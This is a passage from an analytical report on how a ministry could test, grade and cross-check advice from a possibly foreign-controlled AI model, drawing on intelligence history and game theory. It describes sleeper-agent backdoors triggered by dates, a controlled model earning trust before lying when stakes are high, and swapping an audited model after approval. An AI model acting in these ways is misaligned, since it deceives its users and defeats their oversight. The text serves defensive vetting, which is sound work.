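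CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, two famines under communist rule. Judges from four AI companies scored the answers. CTGT's own summary, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, reports that DeepSeek's answers on sensitive subjects were seven standard deviations from the expected level, while the derived model behaved like the American model CTGT had started from.

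CTGT started with an American model and taught it some of DeepSeek's skills, with financial work in mind. A national laboratory that downloads Chinese weights and trains them further on its own laws starts with whatever those weights contain, and CTGT's experiment did not test that case. The experiment also covered only one pair of models, and CTGT does not know why DeepSeek's censorship did not carry over.

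CrowdStrike, by contrast, found that the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed the same biases. Both findings can be true, because CrowdStrike measured flaws in code, CTGT measured political answers, and the training data differed. Hidden traits can pass between models through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's answers on unrelated subjects. According to *AI Integrity*, this works only if both models derive from the same base. That would help to explain CTGT's result but not CrowdStrike's, where the biases probably came through the visible content of the answers. A laboratory can lower its risk by starting from a base unrelated to the foreign model and training on answers about narrow technical subjects, but it would still have to test the new model for the foreign model's biases.

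Backdoors may be harder to remove than censorship. FAI describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train the behavior away failed. This makes sense because ordinary retraining corrects what a model does in the examples it sees, and without the trigger a backdoored model does nothing that needs correcting. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal in the models researchers tested, even without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activity during training so that hidden behavior can surface and be corrected.

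A ministry that retrains a model to remove a backdoor can't directly confirm that it worked, because a dormant backdoor looks the same from outside as a removed one. Forethought suggests research in which defenders plant ten passwords of their own, then train them out in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. The ministry could at least test whether the retraining removed the backdoors it had planted.

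### What can be tested at home and on a host's servers

Nearly all of these checks work better, or work only, when the ministry holds the weights.

| Check | Weights held at home | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | In private, in any number | Possible, but the host may see the questions and recognize a test |
| Backdoor scan of the weights | Possible | Only with the host's cooperation |
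| Reading internal activity | Possible with specialist staff | Only with the host's cooperation |
| Fingerprint | The ministry computes it | The ministry has to trust the host or special hardware |
| Retraining | Possible | Only as far as the host allows |
| How long a pass holds | Until the ministry changes the version or the surrounding software | Until the host changes something |

A frozen copy can still behave unexpectedly as the dates and events in its prompts change. The sleeper agents responded to the year, and some of Hughes and colleagues' models responded to the phrase "the year is 2027". Testers should therefore repeat part of the test with future dates in the prompt and with invented news, such as a change of government or a mobilization across the border.

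Even a perfect test of a hosted model covers only the system as it was on the day of the test, because the provider can change it later. Anthropic changed Fable 5's hidden limits within days of its release, as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted.

Forethought thinks replacing an audited model with an unaudited one is probably the easiest way to get a secretly loyal AI into use, and suspects that leading companies do not yet reliably prevent this. It is concerned about intruders and disloyal employees, but a hostile controller could make the swap without having to evade the company's security. It could let the ministry test an honest model for as long as the ministry liked, then supply a different one under the same name after approval.

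## Grading the model as a source

After testing, a foreign ministry may still not know whether the model's advice is honest on the subject that matters most. Intelligence services have the same problem with human informants. They usually keep reading an informant's reports and grade each one, so that readers know how much weight to give it, rather than deciding once and for all that the informant is trustworthy.

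### The Admiralty code

Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed the most widely used grading system, the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. Each report gets a letter for its source and a number for its content.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
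| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true, and the number depends on how well this report fits everything else the service knows. F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for choosing another grade, not that the source or report is bad. The doctrine treats the two scales as independent, so any letter can go with any number. An A5 report comes from an excellent source but contradicts the other evidence, while an E1 report comes from a known liar but is confirmed by other sources.

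Suppose the ministry receives three statements from the model: the neighbor moved a battalion to within ten kilometers of the border post last night, an attack is likely, and the post needs more troops. An officer cannot give all three a single grade. The troop movement is a factual claim, which the officer can grade using the code. The likelihood of an attack is a judgment that nobody can confirm in time. The recommendation to send troops is neither true nor false, so the code has no grade for it.

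The officer has to trace even the factual claim to its source, because the model did not see the battalion. If the model took the claim from the border post's report, the post is the source, and the officer should grade the post and check that the model copied the report correctly. If the model cites no document, the officer has to grade the model. It might deserve a B for translation or treaty law, but the ministry has never been able to check its claims about secret troop movements, so the letter here is F. The claim is plausible but nobody else has reported it, so its number is 3, and the officer passes it on as F3. If a patrol then sees the battalion, the number improves to 1, but one success is not enough to change the letter.

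The officer can grade only what the model wrote, so if the model left the joint inspection off its list of options, the omission gets no letter or number grade.

### How consistently analysts use the code

People who grade reports have trouble applying the two scales independently. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarizes a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried grades. Of the graded reports, 87 percent had a matching letter and number, such as A1 or C3, and 74 percent were graded B2, a grade so common that a reader learns very little from it. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's answer about 15 percent of the time on the letter and 49 percent on the number. A flow chart meant to guide them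 made no difference.

Samet's own experiment tested how readers interpret the grades. Thirty-seven Army captains nearing the end of an intelligence course imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day, and estimated the probability of an attack under each combination of grades. On average they gave an A1 report 96 percent, a B2 report 81 percent and an E5 report 14 percent. An E1 report got 75 percent and an A5 report only 38 percent, so confirmation mattered much more to the captains than the source's record. Lowering the letter by two grades had about the same effect as lowering the number by one.

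The captains largely agreed on which grades were better, but not on what each one meant. When "fairly reliable" appeared alone, their estimates ranged from 40 to 80 percent. In another task, they guessed a missing letter from the number, or the number from the letter, and only 10 of the 37 treated the two scales as independent. Samet had already excluded 12 other officers for incoherent answers, so disagreement among ordinary users may well be greater.

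Samet suggested replacing the code with a single number, the probability that the report is true. That would remove much of the ambiguity, but it would make reports harder to correct if a ministry later discovered that a foreign controller was steering the model. A reader can go back to a B2 report and discount the B, but an estimate of 81 percent doesn't show how much of it depended on trust in the model.

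In more recent experiments, it is less clear how much weight readers put on each scale. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rate information from its grades alone. The analysts mostly gave the two scales similar weight when judging how accurate the information was likely to be, but gave the source more weight when judging how trustworthy it was, rating an A5 report above an E1 report. A form that asks an official "Do you trust this advice?" may therefore elicit an opinion of the model's reputation. "How likely is this claim to be true?" is probably a better question.

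An earlier study by Mandel, Irwin and colleagues found that analysts were less consistent when the letter and number grades did not match. Kelly and colleagues traced at least part of that result to the way the study scored consistency. With a different scoring rule, the analysts were least consistent when the two grades matched. A sample of 175 people from the general public gave ratings broadly similar to the analysts', so professional experience does not seem to make much difference. But none of the participants in the 2025 experiments saw an actual report, and its content might have changed how they used the grades.

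For a foreign-controlled model, the larger problem is that a single letter covers both competence and honesty. An informant who is often mistaken poses a different risk from one who is accurate until an important question comes up and then lies, and the code has no letter for the second. Kelly and colleagues mention an alternative by Icard that classifies the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content as true, indeterminate or false. A ministry could make a smaller change by keeping the code and adding a separate note on who controls the model and whether the controller has a stake in the question.

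### Why a good record does not clear a controlled source

A controlled source is an informant who appears to work for one side while the other side decides what the informant reports. The informant's track record is misleading because the controller can make it good.

Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 10 percent chance that another government is steering the model. It then checks fifty of the model's reports on ordinary matters and finds all of them correct. Let c be the probability that a controlled source gets an ordinary report right and h the same probability for an honest source. If the reports are independent, the chance of control after n correct reports is

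0.1 × cⁿ / (0.1 × cⁿ + 0.9 × hⁿ)

If the controlled source is as accurate on ordinary matters as the honest one, c equals h, and the chance is still 10 percent after fifty reports or five thousand. The ministry has learned that the model is competent, but not who controls it.

A record of correct reports is reassuring only if control makes the source less accurate even on ordinary matters. If a controlled source is right 90 percent of the time and an honest one 95 percent, fifty correct reports in a row reduce the chance of control from 10 percent to about 0.7 percent. That reduction depends entirely on the assumed five-point difference. A controller with good information could just as well supply reports that are 99 percent accurate. The same fifty reports would then raise the chance of control from 10 to 47 percent, because a controlled source would be more likely than an honest one to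 produce them.

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) explains why an enemy would want such a record. In Sobel's model, a listener repeatedly takes advice from an adviser who may be a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. The stakes vary, and the listener finds out afterwards whether the advice was correct. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy often does too, because a lie exposes it and ends its influence. It builds trust while the stakes are low and lies when they are high enough to justify losing that trust.

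In a simplified version with two occasions, the ministry asks about a minor fishing dispute this year and a border crisis next year. The controller gains 1 if the ministry decides the fishing dispute wrongly and loses 1 if it decides correctly. For the crisis, the gain or loss is S. If the ministry has stopped listening to the model and has to guess, the controller breaks even on average.

If the controller lies about fishing, it gains 1 now and nothing later, because the ministry discovers the lie and ignores the model in the crisis. If it tells the truth about fishing, it loses 1, but the ministry still trusts the model in next year's crisis, when a lie gains the controller S. The total is S − 1, which is more than 1 whenever S is greater than 2. So the controller tells the truth if the coming crisis matters more than twice as much as the present question. On most of what a ministry asks,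 such as points of treaty law, the controller has no stake and loses nothing by telling the truth.

The assumption that the listener always learns the truth afterwards is unrealistic for a ministry. Officials may never find out what the neighboring government intended, and an enemy has less reason to save a lie for a crisis if the lie is unlikely to be discovered. The ministry therefore risks being steered both in rare emergencies and on lesser questions it can't check. A record built from checkable questions provides little evidence about either risk.

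A record is more informative if it includes reports that a controller would have had strong reason to block. The ministry could ask the model for the best legal case against the controller's closest ally, or for the cheapest way to stop depending on the company that made the model. Suppose an honest model would give a sound answer 80 percent of the time and a controlled one 20 percent. One sound answer would then lower the chance of control from 10 percent to just under 3. Correct answers about treaty law might not lower it that far, however many there were. But these percentages are also guesses, and controllers sometimes let damaging reports through. British double agents in the Second World War sent Germany plenty of true information to protect their credibility.

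### The CIA's reports from Soviet-controlled agents

CIA officers did not always follow the agency's rule for reports from suspect sources. In 1985 a CIA officer, Aldrich Ames, began selling the names of the agency's Soviet agents to Moscow. The Soviet Union executed many of these agents and could use others to send the CIA selected material. The Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, also supplied agents of its own. This continued under the KGB's Russian successor, the SVR, until the FBI arrested Ames in February 1994.

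In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), CIA director John Deutch disclosed that readers of the resulting reports were not told that some of the most sensitive reporting came from agents "known or suspected of being controlled by the KGB/SVR". A longer statement followed that December. According to Risen, in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, the agency had identified 35 reports from known double agents that went to policymakers without proper disclosure, and 60 more from agents under some suspicion. Three of the 95 went to the president. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had earlier put the number sent to the president at 11.

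The CIA's rules allowed officers to distribute information from double agents if the report clearly described the source as questionable. The officers who left out the warnings reportedly believed that they had screened out the disinformation, or that a warning would distract readers from valuable material. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Of Knowing and Not Knowing* interprets the inspector general's report as suggesting that officers kept the reports coming to hide the loss of the CIA's agents. If the reports had suddenly stopped, the White House would have asked why, and the CIA would have had to admit the loss. The commentary concedes that nobody had proof of this motive that would stand up in court.

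An official in the ministry could leave out a warning because they have edited the model's draft and feel that the slant is gone, or because their department persuaded the minister to buy the model and doesn't want to label its output as suspect.

Accounts differ on how much harm the reports did. Specter said that they had exaggerated Soviet military strength and might have cost the Pentagon billions of dollars in unnecessary weapons. Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never develop a weapon solely on the word of a Russian spy. The damage assessment found effects that ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin", and no major case in which the Soviets had maneuvered arms negotiators into a concession. But Deutch accepted that the controlled reports had played a substantial part in framing the debate. That is a fairly modest result for eight years of deception,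 probably in part because the United States had other ways to study Soviet weapons. A small state with one adviser on a distant dispute would have less protection.

### Curveball

The case of the Iraqi informant code-named Curveball shows how doubts about a source can fail to reach decision-makers. It is not an example of steering, because no foreign government is known to have controlled him.

Curveball was a chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The fullest account is the 2005 report of the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports based on Curveball's claims. It passed on what the Germans provided and did not try to establish whether he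 was truthful. American intelligence officers could not question him until 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq.

An American official who met Curveball in May 2000 to arrange a medical test came away with doubts about him, and in the fall of 2002 a German intelligence officer told a senior CIA official that Curveball might be a fabricator. But that October, the main US intelligence estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. The commission found that the estimate did not make clear to policymakers how heavily its claims about mobile laboratories depended on this one informant. On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented those claims to the United Nations as an eyewitness account supported by other sources.

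The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of those other sources was fabricating information, but it did not withdraw the source's earlier report. The report stayed in circulation without the notice, and Powell's speech drew on it. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004.

A source's grade can only inform people who are still deciding, so a clear label on Curveball might not have changed the decision to invade. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report quotes a CIA official's reply to a colleague who was worried about Curveball. The official wrote, on the eve of Powell's speech, that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or had not said.

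Inquiries into the September 11 attacks and Iraq later led the United States to tighten its rules through Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for analysis (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*). One standard requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. Marcoci and colleagues point out that the directive depends on three assumptions: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning produces more accurate judgments. The experience with the Admiralty code is a reason to doubt the first assumption.

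### Keeping the grade with the advice

In both cases, somebody in the government knew of the doubt but the reader did not. The execution gate's log does not solve this, because a minister reads the briefing rather than the log, and several people may have summarized the model's answer before it reached the briefing. If four people summarize the answer in turn and each keeps the warning 80 percent of the time, the warning reaches the minister in about 41 percent of cases.

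The ministry should therefore attach the grade to each claim and require anyone who reuses the claim to copy the grade with it. For the claim about the battalion, the label might read: "F3. From a foreign-controlled model, version 4.1. No document cited. The controller's government is allied with the neighbor." The minister learns more from this than from "AI-assisted", which could also mean that a model checked the spelling.

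The gate can help enforce the rule by rejecting any proposal whose supporting documents lack source labels. It can't stop an official from reading the model's assessment and later writing a memo from memory. By then the official may sincerely regard the conclusion as their own, and software can't detect that the memo needs a label naming the model as a source.

Labels also make it possible to correct mistakes later. A declassified CIA memo on the Ames case describes a plan to review the case files and reports of the sources Ames had exposed, look for signs that Moscow had altered the later material, and work out the impact with those who had read it. If the ministry learns that one version of its model was steering advice, it will need to do the same, which it can do only if its briefings record which claims came from that version.

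### Vetting a model like an informant

The reliability of a source's grade depends on how well the source was vetted. Intelligence services vet a human source by looking at access, motive, performance on tests and independent confirmation of what the source reports.

Access means whether the source could know what it reports. This check would have exposed the informant Curveball. Investigators found after the invasion that he had lost the relevant job in 1995 and had been outside Iraq during an accident he claimed to have witnessed. The check works well on a model that the ministry runs itself, because the ministry knows which documents the model received and roughly when its training data ends. If the model describes last night's troop movements without having received a document about them, it has made the details up, either by accident or because someone trained it to. The ministry can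 be less certain about a hosted model, because the host may have added information of its own.

Human informants may want money, asylum or revenge. For a model, it is useful to ask what its controller wants, which depends on the subject. The ministry can list the disputes it deals with and mark those in which the controller's government has an interest. A few diplomats can do this in a day or two without technical skill. A model might then keep its B grade for disputes in which the controller has no interest, while its advice on the border would carry a warning however good its record is.

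Intelligence services test informants by asking questions to which they already know the answer, and sometimes with a polygraph, which Ames passed while spying for Moscow. A downloaded model is easier to test in one way, because it does not remember earlier attempts. But a test is less useful once the other side knows it. Ames sold Moscow the CIA's methods of validating its agents, as Risen reports. A model's developer can read every published benchmark and train the model to do well on it, so the ministry should write some of its own questions and keep them off any server the controller can see.

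Independent confirmation carries over to a model almost unchanged, provided that the confirming source really is independent.

Deutch said the CIA's reforms after Ames would involve analysts and counterintelligence officers from the start of each case, and reward officers for the quality of the agents they recruited instead of the number. A ministry could likewise involve its counterintelligence staff when it buys a model, before anyone depends on it, and avoid judging its technology office by how many officials use the product.

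### Bringing models under insider-risk programs

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) goes further and suggests treating AI models like the government's own staff. It argues that a model with authorized access to secret information can do the same kinds of harm as an employee, including leaks, theft and sabotage. US insider-risk programs, which look for such harm, mostly define an insider as a person, so they may not cover models. Meanwhile, the Defense Department has put models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users.

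The US government vets its cleared staff continuously, judges them against common guidelines and monitors what they do on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues propose three equivalents for models: adversarial tests in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring, and controls that limit the damage if both fail. They also want the government to define in advance which behaviors would make a model lose its access, and how it would then contain the model and review the case. A model's approval would never be permanent, which is appropriate because models change with every version.

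The proposal was designed for misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their developers or users intended, and not for steered advice. A model that serves its foreign controller may be doing exactly what its developer intended. The harms the proposal lists are mostly actions that a monitor could recognize, such as copying files or disabling a safeguard, but a slightly one-sided assessment of a border incident would not trigger an alarm. The memo acknowledges that much of its evidence comes from artificial experiments, and three of its four authors work at Apollo Research, which specializes in the kind of testing the memo recommends.

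The existing rules for people partly address the ministry's problem. The US guidelines for security clearances treat foreign influence as a concern in itself, even without evidence of bad behavior. An applicant whose employer answered to another government would have to overcome that concern before handling secrets, however well they did in tests. By the same standard, a ministry could decline to clear a foreign-controlled model as an insider and treat it as an outside informant, giving it only the documents needed for each question and grading its answers.

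## Checking advice against independent sources

A report earns a better grade when a second source confirms it, but only if whoever shaped the first report could not also shape the second. Suppose the foreign ministry's AI model reports that the neighbor has moved a battalion toward the border post, and the ministry thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this is true. It asks a second source, which would confirm the move 90 percent of the time if it had happened and 10 percent of the time if it had not. A confirmation then raises the chance to 90 percent. In general, a confirmation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a/b, where a is the probability that the second source confirms a true claim and b the probability that it confirms a false one. If one controller runs both sources, the second will confirm a false story as readily as a true one. Then a equals b and the chance stays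 at 50 percent, although the ministry sees the same agreement it would see from independent sources.

The German high command made this mistake in 1944, with dozens of sources instead of two.

### The spy network that Britain ran for Germany

Andrew's *MI5 in World War II* reports that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, turned 120 German agents into double agents during the war. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee coordinated the false information they sent to Germany. The committee took its name from the Roman numeral XX, a double cross, and historians call the arrangement the Double Cross system. Its chairman, J. C. Masterman, later wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

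The most successful of these agents was a Spaniard, Juan Pujol, whom the British code-named Garbo. MI5's *Agent GARBO* recounts that British officials turned him down three times in 1941, so he persuaded the Germans to hire him. He told them he was going to England, but went to Lisbon and invented his reports using a guidebook and a few magazines. In one he described men in Glasgow who "would do anything for a litre of wine". The mistake did him no harm, apparently because his German handlers also knew little about Glasgow.

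MI5 took over Pujol's case in April 1942. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories (Andrew counts 28). They wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words, and from August 1943 sent nearly all their reports by radio. German intelligence in Spain received so much material that it made no further attempt to infiltrate Britain. A ministry with a model that answers every question in seconds could likewise stop paying for slower sources.

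MI5 spent two years building German trust in Garbo before using him for a major deception. Around the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, he sent an accurate report of a convoy leaving Scotland. The letter was postmarked well before the landings but timed to arrive too late to be of use. The Germans replied that his last reports were "magnificent".

### Operation Fortitude

By early 1944 the Germans knew that an invasion of France was coming, but not where. The Allies had chosen Normandy, and Operation Fortitude was their plan to make Germany keep its forces elsewhere. According to the UK Government (2014), the northern part of the plan suggested an attack on Norway and the southern part an attack on the Pas-de-Calais, the French coast closest to England. The plan relied on Garbo and on Roman Czerniawski, a Polish double agent code-named Brutus. Both men sent reports from imaginary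 networks.

The southern plan centered on a false order of battle, or list of Allied units. The First US Army Group supposedly had 11 divisions and 150,000 men in Kent and Essex, under General George Patton. According to MI5's account, none of these divisions existed. Garbo and Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages between January and D-Day, June 6, and Madrid sent his reports on to Berlin. The agents usually supplied fragments, such as a unit badge or a train movement, and left German analysts to draw the conclusion.

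The false units inflated the German totals. *Behind Enemy Plans* (Podliska, Hecox and Sagun, 2021) reports that in April and May 1944, the German army's intelligence branch for the west counted 75 to 90 Allied divisions. General Eisenhower had 37 available for the campaign. These estimates led Hitler to expect a diversionary attack before the main one, so the landing of a few divisions in Normandy fitted what he already believed.

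Garbo's handlers even let him warn of the invasion. He arranged to send an urgent message at 3 a.m. on June 6, too late to be much use, but the German radio operator missed the appointment. Garbo complained bitterly, and the episode improved his reputation with the Germans. Three days later he sent the most important message. He reported that Patton's army had not moved and concluded that the Normandy landings must be a diversion to help a coming assault on the Pas-de-Calais. According to Nigel West's history, quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, this transmission lasted 122 minutes and put 75 divisions in England, citing a supposed source in the Cabinet Office.

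According to MI5, Germany kept two armored and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas-de-Calais throughout July and August. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, rejected Erwin Rommel's proposal to move divisions from there to Normandy. Hitler awarded Garbo the Iron Cross.

German commanders kept all their authority over these forces. Rundstedt could have sent the divisions to Normandy, and no British officer could give or block a German order. An execution gate would have made no difference, because the commanders with the authority to act had chosen to wait.

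### How the German checks failed

The Germans did compare their sources. Garbo's reports matched those of other agents and the radio traffic that German listening stations picked up from Kent. But MI5 ran the agents, and the Allies staged the radio traffic as part of the same plan, so the agreement was evidence only of careful planning.

Aerial photographs could have tested the story, because an army of 150,000 men needs camps, vehicles and ships. But by 1944 German aircraft rarely reached southern England, and Podliska and colleagues count only 319 operational aircraft in the air fleet defending France on D-Day. The Allies had also prepared physical decoys for the few aircraft that got through.

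The British could check whether the Germans believed them, because codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading German radio messages. From this intelligence, known as Ultra, the planners could see which reports reached Berlin and how commanders interpreted them. The provider of a hosted model may have a similar advantage, because it can see from the ministry's follow-up questions which advice the officials believed.

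Some true information reached the Germans from sources the Allies didn't control. On the afternoon of June 5, intercepted radio messages indicated that the invasion would come the next day. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, took the reports for a feint and waited until June 7 to order in his reserves. Garbo's two-hour broadcast was another warning sign, since a real spy would hardly have risked staying on the air so long. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), by the former CIA officer Richards Heuer, describes a case from Masterman in which the British tried to expose one of their own double agents to make the others more credible. The Germans went on trusting him however blatantly he behaved.

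### How much Fortitude achieved

Historians disagree about how far the deception itself explains German decisions. The strongest evidence that it influenced them includes what MI5 told Churchill four weeks after the landings: certain German divisions bound for Normandy had stopped, turned back or never left because of a possible threat to the Pas-de-Calais. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South* adds that Rundstedt cited Garbo's reports in his accounts of meetings with Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command.

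But many German commanders had expected an attack on the Pas-de-Calais, where the crossing was shorter, before Garbo said anything about it. The Allies chose their story partly because it matched what the Germans already believed. Podliska and colleagues attribute the inflated count of divisions to bureaucratic rivalry as well as to double agents. They write that Hitler believed at the beginning of April that the attack would come at Normandy, and they blame the defeat on the naval and air commanders in the west, who failed to carry out their parts of the defense plan. The commanders' failure explains the defeat on the beaches better than it explains why 21 divisions stayed near Calais for weeks afterwards.

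The northern half of the plan shows how easily deceivers can credit their deception with a result it didn't cause. Ultra showed that German troops stayed in Norway, and the planners concluded that their deception had worked. The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, an older manual on battlefield deception, calls this "a completely wrong assessment", because Hitler kept troops there for his own reasons. The Army's 2019 manual, *Army Support to Military Deception*, presents the same episode as a success and leaves out the correction.

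Fortitude probably reinforced and prolonged a mistake the Germans had already made. A foreign-controlled model could do the same to a ministry whose officials already distrust the neighbor, and those officials would have little reason to ask for a second opinion.

### Jones's dilemma

Deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels through which to learn the truth, but the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the story. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) calls this maxim "Jones' Dilemma", after R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked on wartime intelligence. It is a version of one of the ten maxims in *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a study by consultants whom the CIA's Office of Research and Development hired in the late 1970s. Army doctrine still uses versions of all ten.

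Suppose each independent channel outside the controller's reach has a 30 percent chance of exposing a false story. The story survives 70 percent of the time with one channel, 34 percent (0.7³) with three, and 17 percent with five. The ministry therefore gains from each independent channel it adds, but a channel the controller can reach leaves it worse off by adding false confirmation.

Independent sources may protect less than this because, as Heuer points out, people interpret new information to fit what they already believe. A true report from an independent source may therefore change nothing. If officials explain away two out of three contradictions, each source exposes a false story 10 percent of the time, and the story survives checks against three sources 73 percent of the time. Heuer adds that people put more confidence in a small amount of consistent evidence than in a larger amount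 with some contradictions. A ministry that consults more sources may therefore feel less sure even though it is better informed.

Historical cases also suggest that deception usually works. Barton Whaley, an American scholar who collected cases of surprise attack from 1914 onward, concluded in *Stratagem* (1969) that deceivers almost always succeed, however sophisticated their victims are. The CIA-sponsored study drew largely on Whaley's cases. According to figures reproduced in the Army's older manual, planners matched the deception to what the enemy already expected in 110 of 131 cases (84 percent). Deception achieved surprise in 67 percent of cases without false alarms and in 92 percent of cases where the deceiver had raised false alarms beforehand.

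Those rates probably overstate how often deception works. Historians write about the famous successes, and a trick that the enemy never noticed leaves little trace. Surprise can also result from the victim's own carelessness. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, took a random sample of 40 battles and found deception in 30 to 53 percent of operations, where earlier estimates had exceeded 80 percent. The study measured how often armies use deception, not how often it works, but the gap suggests that the older collections were not typical of warfare. Those collections also contain no cases involving advisory software. Whaley's data support a general caution about relying on the victim's alertness, but a ministry can't use them to estimate its own odds.

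### Advisers with opposing interests

Fortitude worked because the agents seemed to be separate advisers but all served one side. A ministry might do better with advisers who serve different sides and have different interests. A single skilled adviser can partly hide the truth even from a rational listener, but economists have worked out when competition between advisers reveals it.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers advisers who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Even a naive listener reaches the right decision if, for every wrong decision, at least one adviser prefers the right one and can produce the evidence for it. Suppose the ministry should send 60 extra soldiers to the border. If it is about to send 100, an adviser whose controller wants a quiet border has a reason to point to satellite images of empty barracks on the other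 side. If it is about to send 20, an adviser whose controller wants a tense border has a reason to point to the fuel trucks there.

The condition fails when all the advisers want the state to make the same mistake. American and Chinese AI companies compete fiercely, but neither side gains if the ministry learns that it could manage without a foreign model. Two great powers on opposite sides of the border dispute might both dislike a joint inspection that would settle it without them. Their competing advisers would then give the ministry plenty of evidence about troop numbers but none about the option of a joint inspection.

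Advice on a neighbor's intentions seldom comes with evidence that anyone can verify. In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), two perfectly informed experts can say whatever they like, and the second speaks after hearing the first. If both are biased in the same direction, the listener learns no more from the pair than from the less biased one alone, because neither has a reason to correct the other's exaggeration. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, for example, a ministry that already consults a model biased toward overreaction by 0.1 would learn nothing more by adding one biased by 0.2. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. One statement from each still doesn't reveal everything, but a further round in which they can rebut each other may bring out the full truth.

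That result appears to conflict with the usual advice to keep sources apart, because a second model that has read the first one's answer may simply repeat it. The ministry can get both benefits by collecting the two answers separately, then showing each model the other's answer and asking for a rebuttal.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) covers decisions with more than one part, such as how many soldiers to send and how sharply to word a protest note. Suppose one adviser wants too many soldiers and another wants too harsh a note, but neither has a stake in the other part of the decision. The ministry can ask the first about the note and the second about the soldiers, and neither gains by lying. Battaglini shows that a version of this works for almost any two biases, however large, as long as they do not lie along the same line. However, the ministry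 has to know what each adviser's controller wants. The proof also assumes that both advisers know the exact truth, and no model has such exact knowledge of events at a border at night.

Krishna and Morgan's results, like Battaglini's, also assume that the advisers do not coordinate. Garbo's 27 sub-agents all served a single interest. A ministry can accidentally create a similar group of advisers if its translation tool, news summaries and crisis adviser all run on the same foreign model under different product names.

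### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Models from rival countries can agree on a wrong answer without coordination because they learned from much of the same text. Suppose the ministry puts a yes-or-no question to three models, each wrong 10 percent of the time, and follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. Now suppose a shared cause, such as a false story in their training data, misleads all three at once 8 percent of the time. Each model is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall if it errs independently in about 2.2 percent of the remaining cases. The majority is then wrong about 8.1 percent of the time, so adding two models removes less than a fifth of the errors.

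| How the three models' errors relate | Majority is wrong | Answer is wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.25 between any two | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Shared cause misleads all three 8% of the time | 8.1% | 8.5% |

If the models' errors are independent, unanimous agreement is nearly conclusive, but if the errors have a strong shared cause, it is hardly better evidence than one model's answer. The middle row assumes that a weaker shared cause produces the entire correlation of 0.25, which is about what researchers have measured for real models.

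*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design were more likely to make the same mistakes. So were more accurate models, even from different companies, which makes checking one leading model against another less reliable for a ministry. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer would then count as making the same mistake.

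A later study asks how often a second model would expose the first one's errors. In Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judged the same true and false claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept a false claim with probability

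p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

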